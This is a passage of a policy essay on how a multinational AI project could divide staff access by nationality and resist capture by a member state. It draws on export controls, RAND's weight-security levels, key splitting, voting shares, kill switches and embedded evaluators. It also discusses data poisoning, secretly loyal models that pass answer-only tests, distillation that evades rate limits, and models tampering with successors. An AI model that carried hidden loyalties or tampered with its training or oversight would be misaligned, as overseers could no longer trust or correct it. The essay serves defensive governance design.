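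In July 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme, days after Turkey received a Russian air-defence system that the Americans feared could collect data on the aircraft. Turkish staff had to leave by the end of the month. Nobody accused them of passing on secrets, and their competence had nothing to do with the decision. Turkish firms were making more than 900 of the aircraft's parts, and the Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million on moving that work. It kept buying some Turkish parts for years after the staff had left, because new factories took longer to qualify.

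### Why Russia left CERN and stayed at ITER

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN moved to end its cooperation agreement with Russia, while ITER kept Russia as a member. CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status in March and declared in June that it intended to let the agreement lapse. The agreement ended on 30 November 2024. About 500 researchers at Russian institutes lost their access, though some kept working by moving to institutes elsewhere. The cutoff applied to anyone employed by a Russian institute, including a Briton, but not to a Russian employed by a British university.

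Russia had never been a CERN member state, so it had no vote on the decision. The agreement also ran for a fixed term, so the Council could end cooperation by not renewing it. Russian institutes contributed people, equipment and a few percent of the running costs of the main experiments. The other participants could replace these contributions, though it would take effort.

In June 2024 the CERN Council made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna. It kept its agreement with JINR on the ground that the institute was an international organisation, although it is in Russia and Russia pays most of its budget. Ukraine, an associate member of CERN, objected. A Russian physicist employed at Dubna could therefore continue working at CERN, while one employed in Moscow could not. The decision kept a scientific channel open, but critics could fairly say that the distinction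 rested on formal affiliation.

ITER's founding agreement gives Russia a seat on the Council and has no procedure for expelling a member. The other six members could have stopped cooperating with Russia only by breaking the treaty or persuading it to leave. They also needed the parts Russia was making, which included superconductors, electrical equipment and one of the six ring-shaped magnets that circle the reactor. The magnet left St Petersburg by ship in November 2022 and reached the site in early 2023. Getting a replacement from another country would have taken years, and ITER was already behind schedule.

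Both bodies acted on political judgement as well as law, and comparing them cannot show how much each mattered. European governments had their own reasons to keep fusion going. But the bodies' designs made one choice easy and the other difficult, because ITER had shared out production in a way that made each member hard to remove.

### Thefts, and the people the rules miss

The danger behind these rules is real. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on military aircraft, including the F-35. Linwei Ding stole trade secrets about AI from Google. Countries can also lose expertise legally. Strider Technologies, an American intelligence firm, reported in 2022 that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos had gone on to research posts in China, some in fields such as hypersonic missiles. Keeping such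 people out of sensitive work addresses that loss, because a government cannot take back what a person has learned.

But rules based on nationality miss many thieves. Su's partners took the files over the internet, so no rule about visitors would have stopped them. Chi Mak and Dongfan Chung, engineers convicted in the 2000s of passing American military and aerospace technology to China, were naturalised US citizens, so deemed-export rules did not apply to them. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which software lacks. That objection is weaker against controls on model weights than against controls on remote use, because a project can keep its weights on a few guarded machines and record who accesses them.

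The rules also restrict people who have done nothing wrong. Under civilian law, a person can change category by changing citizenship, but the military rules count a former nationality for life. Older staff guidance in the University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* says that the State Department also considers country of birth, although the regulation mentions only citizenship and residency. A cautious employer that follows such guidance will turn away people the law would have allowed.

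The resulting loss of talent is harder to measure. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities after a federal campaign against Chinese economic espionage, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Some of them may never leave, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer. Rozenshtein expects that controls on model weights would make it very hard for American AI companies to recruit foreign researchers. A joint project would be affected sooner than a company, since it cannot replace its foreign staff with Americans and remain joint.

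### What the founding treaty would have to settle

The members would need to grant the project's staff a standing licence before anyone started work. The second letter to Anthropic shows that the US government can grant one, because it exempted both named organisations and their foreign employees from the requirement. The licence should depend on the project's own clearance and state expressly that a second or former nationality does not cancel it. Otherwise the host's military rules would override the vetting the members had agreed on, and people like Anna would learn this only after moving their families.

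An executive promise would be too weak. Congress overrode Roosevelt's with the McMahon Act, and in June 2026 a Commerce Department letter changed the rules for a company's whole foreign workforce in one evening. The United States would have to consent through a statute that limits the department's power to send such letters to the project. The statute should also require notice, perhaps 90 days, before any new control applies to existing staff. The US government would want an exception for emergencies. The other members could accept one if it expired after a few weeks and suspended everyone's access to the controlled item, including Americans', so that the United States could not use a security alarm to continue the work alone.

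The treaty would also have to say what happens when some members impose sanctions on another. CERN's renewable agreements make it easy to drop a partner, which would worry any state that was giving up its own programme to join. The ITER agreement has no expulsion clause, which protects every member, including Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. As a middle course, the treaty could let the other members suspend a member's vote and its access to new work by a large majority, while its nationals on direct contracts kept their jobs. Secondees would be harder to protect, because their own government could recall them the same day.

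## Dividing access by nationality inside a joint AI project

A standing licence would let foreign engineers work on a joint AI project without breaking the host's export law, but the members would still have to decide what each engineer may see, use and change. Galileo had one secret signal, and the EU divided access to it by country. An AI project has at least five things to protect, and a rule that protects one may fail to protect another, or even make it less safe.

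### What an insider could copy, remember or alter

The model weights are the most valuable of the five. They fill terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, and a thief has to move a very large file past the project's monitoring. An insider could also alter the weights by training the model a little further or by swapping the stored file. Comparing a finished model's digital fingerprint with a protected record would expose a swap, but the weights change constantly during training, so a fingerprint cannot show whether a change made then was authorised.

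Training code and methods are small enough for a person to memorize. RAND's 2024 study of weight security, led by Sella Nevo, makes this point about a model's architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training starts. Many more people need to know the architecture than need the weights. An insider can also alter the code, for example by adding a step that teaches the model to favour one government.

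Much training data comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so a rival can gather similar data. Altering the data is a greater danger than stealing it, since planted examples could teach the model a hidden behaviour. Nobody can copy or memorise a data centre, but a technician could replace a cable or a chip's internal software with a version that records what passes through it, and the host country could seize the building.

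Safety test results are short and easy to remember, and a list of ways around a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to misuse it. A tester could also do harm by deleting the record of a failed test, because the members might then release a model they would otherwise have withheld.

### Who needs access to what

One option is to give each role only the access its work requires. In the table, "in pairs" means two people of different nationalities must approve the step.

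| Role | Model weights | Training code and methods | Training data | Computers | Safety test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method researchers | Put questions to the model | Read their own area, propose changes | Read samples | Submit jobs | Read summaries |
| Training engineers | Start and stop training, no copying | Change in pairs | Read | Submit jobs | Read summaries |
| Data staff | None | Read the filtering code | Change in pairs | Submit jobs | None |
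| Site technicians | None | None | None | Repair in pairs | None |
| Safety testers | Question and retrain a guarded copy | Read | Read | Submit jobs | Write, after a second tester repeats the test |
| Security officers | Approve copies in pairs | Read the log of changes | Read the log of changes | Admit people in pairs | None |
| National delegates | Hold part of the key | None | None | Visit | Read in full |

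Safety testers have the most access, because they cannot look for a planted fault without reading the code and data that might contain it. This access makes them attractive targets for foreign intelligence services, so the group should be small and include people from every member that wants a place. Delegates read the full test results because their governments vote on whether to release the model.

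### Nationality, need and mixed pairs

The simplest rule would admit only some members' nationals to the sensitive work. It is most useful for protecting methods, because engineers who go home take their knowledge of them along, as Britain's scientists did in 1946. But a ban on foreigners would have stopped few of the spies who took atomic or NATO secrets. It also removes the foreign colleagues who might notice if someone altered the work.

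Granting access by need, regardless of nationality, limits what any one spy can reveal, but it does not control who fills the jobs. For example, all the engineers who need to change the training code might come from the same country.

Mixed pairs address that gap. If 50 engineers can change the code and one person in 200 is a spy, as in the invented project in the discussion of vetting, the chance that at least one of the 50 is a spy is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22 percent. If the engineers work in 25 fixed pairs and both partners must approve each change, a spy needs a partner who is also a spy. The chance that at least one pair consists of two spies is about 25 × (1/200)², or 1 in 1,600.

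This calculation assumes that if one partner is disloyal, the other is no more likely to be. That would not hold for two people from the same country, because one government could instruct both, so the partners should come from different countries. Pairing does not protect methods that people can remember, because a partner cannot see what a colleague has memorised. The chance that there is a spy among the 50 is still 22 percent.

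Requiring mixed-nationality pairs also limits how many engineers can work at once. If 40 of the 50 engineers were American and 10 came from elsewhere, the project could form only 10 mixed pairs at a time, compared with 25 if any two people could work together. The governments of those 10 could stop all changes to the code by recalling them, unless the project had trained understudies.

The best combination grants access by need, requires two people of different nationalities for any step that could alter something, and caps the share of sensitive posts that one state's nationals may hold. Nationality then limits how many people a government has in a group but does not bar anyone outright.

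### RAND's five security levels

RAND ranks protection for model weights by the attackers it should usually defeat. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it asks of staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Regular training and fake phishing emails to test it |
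| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Background checks for all, with extensive screening every six months for people near the weights |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | A reliability programme, occasional integrity tests, no phones near the weights |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Nobody works alone with the system; key people get physical protection |

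At level 3, RAND also suggests limiting how many people have each kind of access to the weights. Up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights through a channel that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 could work on them directly inside an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. Two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code.

Nationality still matters when access is based on need, because one state's nationals could combine their limits on outgoing data. One of RAND's examples gives each of 50 accounts a quota of 1 gigabyte a month. A single thief would need 83 years to remove a model of 1,000 gigabytes. RAND advises assuming that the useful part is at least ten times smaller, which cuts the time to about eight years. If one government could instruct the holders of 20 accounts, they could together remove 100 gigabytes in five months if monitoring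 missed the pattern. A cap on how many accounts one state's nationals may hold would lengthen that time, whatever each person's reason for access.

Level 4 adds a personnel reliability programme modelled on the one the United States uses for people who handle nuclear weapons. It also delays changes to the software around the weights by about 24 hours, so that more colleagues can see them. RAND admits that it is unclear how well integrity tests predict behaviour, but says that some kinds have deterred misconduct. Level 5 has rules like those for top-secret intelligence, and weekly inspections for drill holes and replaced cables. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach that level, and Belfield wrote the same year that no AI company had reached level 3.

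RAND sorts people by what their work requires. A project would probably need a government's help to reach the upper security levels, though, and that help could bring in a nationality rule. Belfield points out that staff at many government sites must be citizens or even native-born, and must have no close relatives in hostile states. Anna Orlova, the fictional physicist with Russian and British passports, would fail that test. If the members borrowed the host's security system, they could adopt a nationality rule that their own council never discussed.

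The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on the lowest two levels and disagreed about the highest. Some insisted that weights could not be safe unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They disagreed most about the measures that would slow work and damage collaboration, which would also affect a multinational staff most.

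### A core in the United States

Under Belfield's plan, the United States would build a very large computing site on its own soil with companies and with allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and several European states. American agencies would run the site's physical, computer and personnel security. The project would start with a pilot and grow if that went well. Chipmakers might then sell their newest chips to the project first, or for a time only to it, so that the largest training runs would move there.

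The plan excludes adversaries, above all China, because of the risk of theft. It sorts allies into tiers modelled on the F-35 programme, in which a country's financial contribution affected how much technology it received, which contracts its firms could bid for and when it got the aircraft. Belfield expects that the US government would consult the allies and then decide.

Allies could send the finished model questions over a network, or a licensed company or agency in each country could receive the weights and run the model there. Belfield compares the second option with an enrichment plant that ships low-grade uranium to power stations under inspection. The licensed bodies would have to accept similar checks against copying and dangerous retraining. Distributing the weights would weaken American control over the product, but it would also give thieves more sites to attack.

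Belfield argues that having partners makes it harder to train a model secretly or use it by surprise, because the project has to tell them when a training run will happen and how much computing it will use. This might also reassure adversaries somewhat, and the project could show them edited test results. But the argument works only if allied staff are there to check the official account. American security officers would decide whom to admit, so they could keep allied engineers away from the run that allied governments most wanted to watch. The founding agreement could reduce this risk by reserving some training and testing posts for allied nationals, and by stopping sensitive work while those posts are empty.

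Belfield ranks an allied project as less secure than a purely American one but better on legitimacy and safety. The ranking is based on judgement rather than measurements, and it doesn't address how much of the safety advantage would remain if the allies funded the project but stayed out of its core.

### European plans with two layers

The European proposals divide access by membership. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory with two security tiers. In the lower tier, programme directors would fund universities and companies across Europe. In the upper tier, in-house teams in secure premises would handle work with dangerous uses, such as AI that finds software flaws, with very little outside collaboration. The laboratory's leadership would assign each programme to a tier after a three-month trial.

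Full members would vote and have access to upper-tier models. Partial members would be limited to less sensitive research and products. The first full members would be states of the EU and the wider European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, for a total of 33 if all of them joined. No single country's nationals would be likely to fill the core, so capture would be harder than under Belfield's plan, but many more governments could place someone inside or press a national already there.

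Dividing access by a country's membership does not settle how to treat individuals. A French citizen with family in a hostile state might be admitted while a trusted Japanese engineer could not apply. Petropoulos and colleagues partly recognise this problem for companies, and would let the laboratory exclude firms with worrying ties to other governments even if they came from full-member countries. They also want a plan, written beforehand, that lists which advances in AI would trigger wider security clearances, stricter vetting or more centralised work. Staff could read those terms before they moved to the laboratory, unlike the foreign employees of Anthropic who lost access to two models in one evening in June 2026.

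Europe has since started a smaller project. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced the European Future AI Initiative, a joint venture of governments and companies, on 2 December. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. Petropoulos and colleagues had asked for €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote from another outlet's article, reports seven founding countries and 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously.

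Le Fil IA describes the new laboratory as open and non-profit. An open laboratory, like CERN, has little to leak, so it has little need for security tiers at first. If one of its models later proved too dangerous to publish, the founders would have to divide access among staff they had hired for open research. They could avoid some of that trouble by agreeing, before hiring starts, on what would trigger restrictions and what the new rules would be.

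### Nine states and one locked model

The Forethought proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill would split the encrypted weights among nine founding states: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If engineers found it feasible, two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the finished model. This would protect against the host without depending on the staff.

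A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 lets any six of the nine states unlock the weights together. If each state instead held a ninth of the file, all nine would have to cooperate to rebuild it. The project encrypts the weights with a single key and divides the key among the states. Two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and six fix a particular kind of more complicated curve. The key is the height at which that curve crosses the vertical axis, and each state receives one other point on the curve. Six states can combine their points to work out the curve and find the key, but five learn nothing about it.

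Any six of the nine members can unlock the model. There are 84 possible groups of six, and 28 of them leave out the United States. Any four members can block access, because the other five are too few. The five English-speaking members, which already share intelligence closely, would need one more partner, so the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could block them by acting together.

If t of n states must agree to unlock the model, any n − t + 1 of them can block it. With nine states and a threshold of five, the English-speaking members could unlock the model by themselves. At a threshold of eight, any two states could block it, but the other eight could still act without the United States. American consent would be necessary only at a threshold of nine, which would also require every other state's consent and would lock the model permanently if a single part were lost.

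The proposal's rules for unlocking the model weights do not match its rules for voting on their release. The United States would have enough votes to block a release, but six other founders could still unlock the weights. The members would have to choose whether the cryptography should enforce the treaty or provide a way around it.

Splitting the key has a clear advantage over rules for staff because the people who hold the parts would openly represent their governments. Nobody would have to pretend to be neutral, and recalling a secondee would not affect the lock. But the founders would have to trust the people who make the key, since an engineer who kept a spare copy of it, or of the unlocked weights, would defeat the scheme. Specialists from all nine states should watch the key being made and check that the project has erased every unlocked copy of the weights it does not need.

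### The weights have to be unlocked to run

A model must be unlocked before a chip can run it. Nine governments could hardly approve each question from each user, so six of them would approve once, and an unlocked copy would then sit in a data centre, perhaps for months. MacAskill would put half of the computing in the United States, though he says he fears that Washington might take full control of the data centres once the project had built a very capable model. The six approvals would not prevent Washington from seizing a data centre where the model was already unlocked, and it would not need the key to use that copy.

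The split gives even less protection during training, because there is no finished file to divide and the chips rewrite the weights continuously for weeks or months. A host that wanted the model could wait until training was nearly complete and then take the machines. MacAskill's kill switches might stop the computers, but the host would have time to look for the switches first.

Confidential computing could narrow this gap by keeping the weights encrypted until they are inside a sealed part of the chip that runs only approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important, but RAND noted that the versions then available for AI chips did not protect against physical attack, which a host has the time and access to carry out. In 2026 Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth among the top priorities for AI security and a tamper-proof module for holding weights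 eighth, so neither was finished.

The members could also check the site together. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre whose hardware and code rival states would jointly inspect, so that each could trust its calculations without seeing the others' secrets. They designed it to check whether states were obeying rules on AI, and think such checks in data centres could be possible after a few years of serious effort. A joint project could adapt the idea for its own site, perhaps in a country that has no AI industry to favour.

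Inspectors from several members would have to be present when builders installed the machines and whenever a technician replaced a part, so this method also depends on a mixed staff. The host could still cut the power or occupy the building. If it occupied the building and the sealed chips resisted tampering, it would have the hardware but not a usable model.

### What the divisions cost

The stricter rules would slow safety work along with everything else. Popular software for finding faults and studying what happens inside a model needs full access to the weights, which RAND notes would break its level 3 rules. Common software for building AI would probably fail the level 4 review because it relies on too much outside code. At level 5, the project would leave the system down rather than break a security rule to repair it. Belfield adds the discomfort of small windowless rooms and bans on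 familiar office software.

Secrecy also hides mistakes. Belfield partly blames it for exaggerated American fears about the number of Soviet bombers and missiles during the Cold War, since few people could examine the evidence. A small inner team could make a similar mistake about its model, and talented outsiders could not correct it. The table above gives safety testers wide access for this reason.

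Foreign engineers who help build a system they are not allowed to see are likely to resent the restriction, and some will leave. Their governments may react too. MacAskill lists a ban on citizens working for American AI projects among the threats that other countries could use to win a place in a joint project. If that project favoured one nationality, governments that had already joined would have the same grievance about being excluded, and they would have staff to withdraw.

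The most serious problem with dividing access by nationality is that it weakens the protection mixed staffing should provide. If only one country's nationals may train the model, control the accounts and approve the tests, they can capture that work without breaking an access rule. MacAskill's draft treaty lets the members set limits on the model's principles, for example to prevent loyalty to a single country or person. The other members could vote for that limit, but they would have to take the favoured nationals' word that the training had followed it.

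None of these rules covers the model's answers. A company can collect many answers and train a rival model to imitate them, a practice called distillation. In 2023, Microsoft researchers trained a small model, Orca, on explanations written by GPT-4. Distillation is cheaper than stealing the weights and needs nobody inside the project, only permission to ask questions. Member governments and their companies would have that permission, since using the model is part of what they pay for. RAND recommends limiting how fast each user can draw answers and blocking patterns that look like distillation, but a patient user could spread questions over time and across many accounts to avoid these limits. The project would need a treaty rule on what members may train with the answers, and someone with the right to inspect the models they build at home.

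## Testing a staffing plan against capture

MacAskill's draft treaty is specific enough to test against the five ways a member state could capture a joint project: instructing its nationals on the staff, placing them in decision-making posts, withdrawing them, secretly altering the product, and seizing the site. He calls the plan a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but anyone who proposes a joint AI project will have to specify the same details.

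Forethought's published draft contains no rule on the nationality of staff. The project would contract the work to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. All three are American or American-owned, so most of the people building the model would report to managers the member governments had not appointed. Any requirement for mixed staffing would have to be written into the contract.

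### What 52 percent of the votes decides

The United States would hold 52 percent of the project's equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Members would vote in proportion to their equity. Ordinary matters would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds, including which company to hire, what limits to put on the model's principles, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and how to amend the treaty. The nine founders together would hold 67 percent, just enough to pass a major decision. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, losing any one of them would cut the total to about 65 percent, which is too little.

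These are shares of equity, however, and not all equity carries a vote. MacAskill would sell 23 percent in stages to countries and companies, but companies could not vote. He reserves the last 10 percent for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that have agreed not to train rival models, and it is unclear whether that equity would carry votes. The American share of the votes depends on who holds these two portions and how much of that equity can vote.

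| Who votes | Voting equity (points) | US share of votes | Extra points the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, countries in good standing, and countries that buy all of the 23 percent | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Founders, and countries that buy all of the 23 percent | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| Founders and countries in good standing, with companies buying all of the 23 percent | 77 | 67.5% | None |
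| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The bottom row could describe the project's first day, before anyone else had bought in. The United States could then amend the treaty alone. It would lose that power only once states outside the founding group held more than 11 points of voting equity.

MacAskill's summary of the plan closes this gap, but his draft treaty does not. In the summary, a major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States would then need five partners no matter how the equity was sold. The smaller founders should insist on that condition before they argue about percentages.

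MacAskill based the voting rules on those of Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and important decisions needed another 12.5 points from other members. For budgets, contracts and launches, that requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent.

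Intelsat shows that a dominant member can later agree to give up votes. MacAskill's treaty also provides for renegotiation, no more than five years after the project builds AI that can do essentially all paid work, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. By then the United States might no longer need its partners' money, chips or engineers, so it would have much less reason to make concessions than in 1973.

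MacAskill's list of major decisions leaves out senior appointments, site security and the approval of technical changes. Winning votes on these matters would not be capture, but the United States could lawfully choose the people who hold the posts and then unlawfully instruct them.

### Three signatures and 2,000 people

A hypothetical project has 2,000 staff, 52 percent of them American, and three people must sign off each change to the training code. If the project picks the three at random, all of them will be American 14 percent of the time (0.52³). Over ten separate draws, there is a 78 percent chance of this happening at least once, so a government that wanted to get a change through could wait for a favourable draw. If two signatures out of three were enough, Americans could approve the change on their own 53 percent of the time.

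A rule that the three signatories must have three different nationalities cuts all of these figures to zero. An American engineer acting on instructions would then have to persuade or deceive two foreign colleagues. A mixed staff helps most here, because the rule guards against both secret instructions and the packing of important posts. The rule also has to cover computer account administrators, since one who can sign in as someone else doesn't need a colleague's approval.

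The same rule does not reduce the risk of leaks. If each of the 2,000 people has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the project's main secret, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 86 percent. Restricting the secret to 100 people lowers it to about 10 percent, and restricting it to 20 lowers it to 2 percent. A group of 20 can still include signatories of three nationalities.

### When people do not act independently

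Both calculations assume that each person acts alone. In fact, staff share employers and their governments have alliances.

Suppose each of the three signatories has a 1 percent chance of approving a harmful change. If they decide independently, all three will approve it one time in a million. If there is also a 2 percent chance that something sways all three at once, such as managers desperate to meet a deadline or three allied governments that have agreed on the change, the chance that all three approve rises to about 2 percent, about 20,000 times as high.

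An American, a Briton and a Canadian would satisfy the three-nationality rule, although their governments share intelligence closely. Under MacAskill's plan, all three might also work for the same contractor. The rule would be stronger if it required at least one signatory from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany, and at least one on the project's own payroll. Finding enough qualified engineers from those four countries might slow the work.

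Leaks, by contrast, become less likely when staff act in groups. Suppose the 2,000 staff form 200 groups of ten, and each group has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking together. The average number of leakers is still two, but the chance of any leak falls from 86 percent, if staff act independently, to 18 percent. But any leak would involve ten people, who could copy more and cover for one another. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, so the arithmetic is useful for comparing rules but not for predicting how safe a project would be.

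### If a member recalls its people

Like mixed pairs, a three-nationality rule lets governments stop the work by recalling their staff. The United States could do this even without the rule, because it supplies 1,040 of the 2,000 people in the invented example. A member with 40 people could stop the work only if the rule required one of its own nationals to sign, so the project should not promise founders that each of their signatures will be required. Deputies from several countries would cover most absences, as NATO's experience of recalls in 2011 and 2016 suggests.

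The founders also need to agree on what happens when too few nationalities remain. If the project then accepted two signatures, the host could gain from driving foreigners away, for example by refusing to renew their visas. Sensitive work should instead stop until a third nationality is available. The United States might accept the stop and carry on alone with its returning engineers, who would know most of the methods. The other founders would still have half the computers, but they would be better off than Britain was in 1946 only if their own people had learned to manage a large training run.

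### Kill switches and the American half of the computers

MacAskill would put half of the computing in the United States because Washington would be unlikely to join otherwise and electricity is cheaper there. He relies partly on kill switches that all nine founders could use to guard against an American seizure. Foreign engineers on the site could notice preparations, such as new guards or sudden changes to their access, in time for the founders to use the switches.

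*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes letting technical staff as well as leaders trigger an emergency pause in a project run by the US government alone. A joint project could give the same right to foreign engineers at each site, so they could halt a training run before a seizure instead of only reporting it afterwards.

MacAskill does not specify how many governments must agree before a switch works. If any one of the nine can use it, each can halt the project over an unrelated quarrel. If each government had a 1 percent chance of doing this in a given year, an invented figure, a needless shutdown would happen in about one year in 12. If six must agree, the United States and three friendly founders could keep the machines running by refusing. A threshold of three would be a reasonable compromise. It would stop one angry government from acting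 alone but still let the founders outside the English-speaking group act without the others.

If the shutdown switch depends on an incoming signal, the host, which controls the cables, could disable it by cutting them. The founders could instead make the computers stop unless fresh permission arrives every few days, so that cutting the cables would shut them down. But an ordinary network failure could also shut them down, and a host with months of physical access might find a way round the mechanism. No switch can recover copies of the weights already made, and splitting the key among the founders protects only the locked copies.

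### When AI does much of the work

Mixed staffing works partly because capture usually takes several people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that countries have a similar protection against coups, and that advanced AI could remove it. Even dictators have depended on soldiers, officials and workers, and soldiers have often refused to help in coups. If AI systems that obeyed one leader replaced these people, the leader would no longer need the consent of the people they replaced.

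If AI agents wrote the code, ran the training and checked the results in a joint project, whoever directed the agents would need few human colleagues, foreign or otherwise. Member states would also gain much less leverage from recalling their engineers, since agents could take over the work. Smaller members would lose the most because their skilled staff are among their few means of pressure.

A study of one leading developer gives a partial indication of how close this is. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Over 11 weeks, METR's team studied internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).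 The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. It measures how fast models improve, not how many decisions people have handed over. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If AI doubled the number of code changes and the project kept the same reviewers, each change would get half as much attention, and the three signatures on its form would be weaker evidence of careful review.

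AI matters most where a state must put many people to work against the rules or replace many who have left. It makes less difference to seizing the site or secretly altering the product, because neither ever required many of the staff.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that different human teams control different stages of development even after AI can do all the work. One team might write the model's principles, another turn them into training data, and a third run the training. In a joint project, people of different nationalities could lead the teams. Each AI agent would need a record of who started it and what instructions it received, and any change to its standing instructions would need the same three signatures as a change to the code.

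### A model that serves someone else

If the product is an AI model, it could also be disloyal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, such as a foreign government or a company executive, without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. Researchers have already trained such models in small-scale demonstrations, and the models pass tests in which the examiner sees only their answers.

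A treaty ban on such loyalties would do little unless members could check for them. IAPS's *AI Integrity* recommends securing the computers used for training, recording where the data came from, testing the finished model and monitoring it in use, and describes all four defences as significantly underdeveloped. Foreign staff with access to the code and data can help with each defence, while a delegate who receives only the finished model has a much harder task.

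MacAskill's proposed monopoly would make it harder to check AI systems for a hidden loyalty. Member states would need the project's approval to train large models outside it, which should reduce racing and leave more time for safety. But Davidson and colleagues warn that the auditors of a single leading project would have to rely on its own AI systems, which might share the hidden loyalty. With several comparable projects, one developer's models could monitor another's. Under the draft treaty, the project could let a few members build independent models for checking, though these would probably be weaker than the model they examined.

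### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two American developers let outsiders work inside their offices, the closest existing practice to having foreign staff watch a training run. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is too late, because a model could cause harm inside the company or tamper with its successor long before release. The same reasoning applies to a government that alters a model during training.

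Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions.

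OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Their terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit with access to a handful of models and selected internal tests, and says this is not "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators, decides on any request to see more, and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a hidden loyalty could spread from those models to later ones.

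Apollo Research has placed six people at OpenAI for four months, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits on its work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the scheme but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise.

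Anthropic's terms are better for detecting misconduct, but they share a weakness with OpenAI's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued before the scheme began that METR had too few staff, close social ties to the industry, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Anthropic's chief executive had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. A joint project's treaty could give evaluators the same protection. Each member could send its own evaluators, and neither the contractor nor the host could remove them without the consent of the other founders.

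Publishing the findings is a separate difficulty. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its report on Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full text, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

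Member governments would be in Byrne's position if their project's contractor could decide what they read. Transluce's agreement is a better precedent, because a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings. A joint project could send the complete findings to every national delegation on the same day, under its own secrecy rules, and publish a redacted version later.
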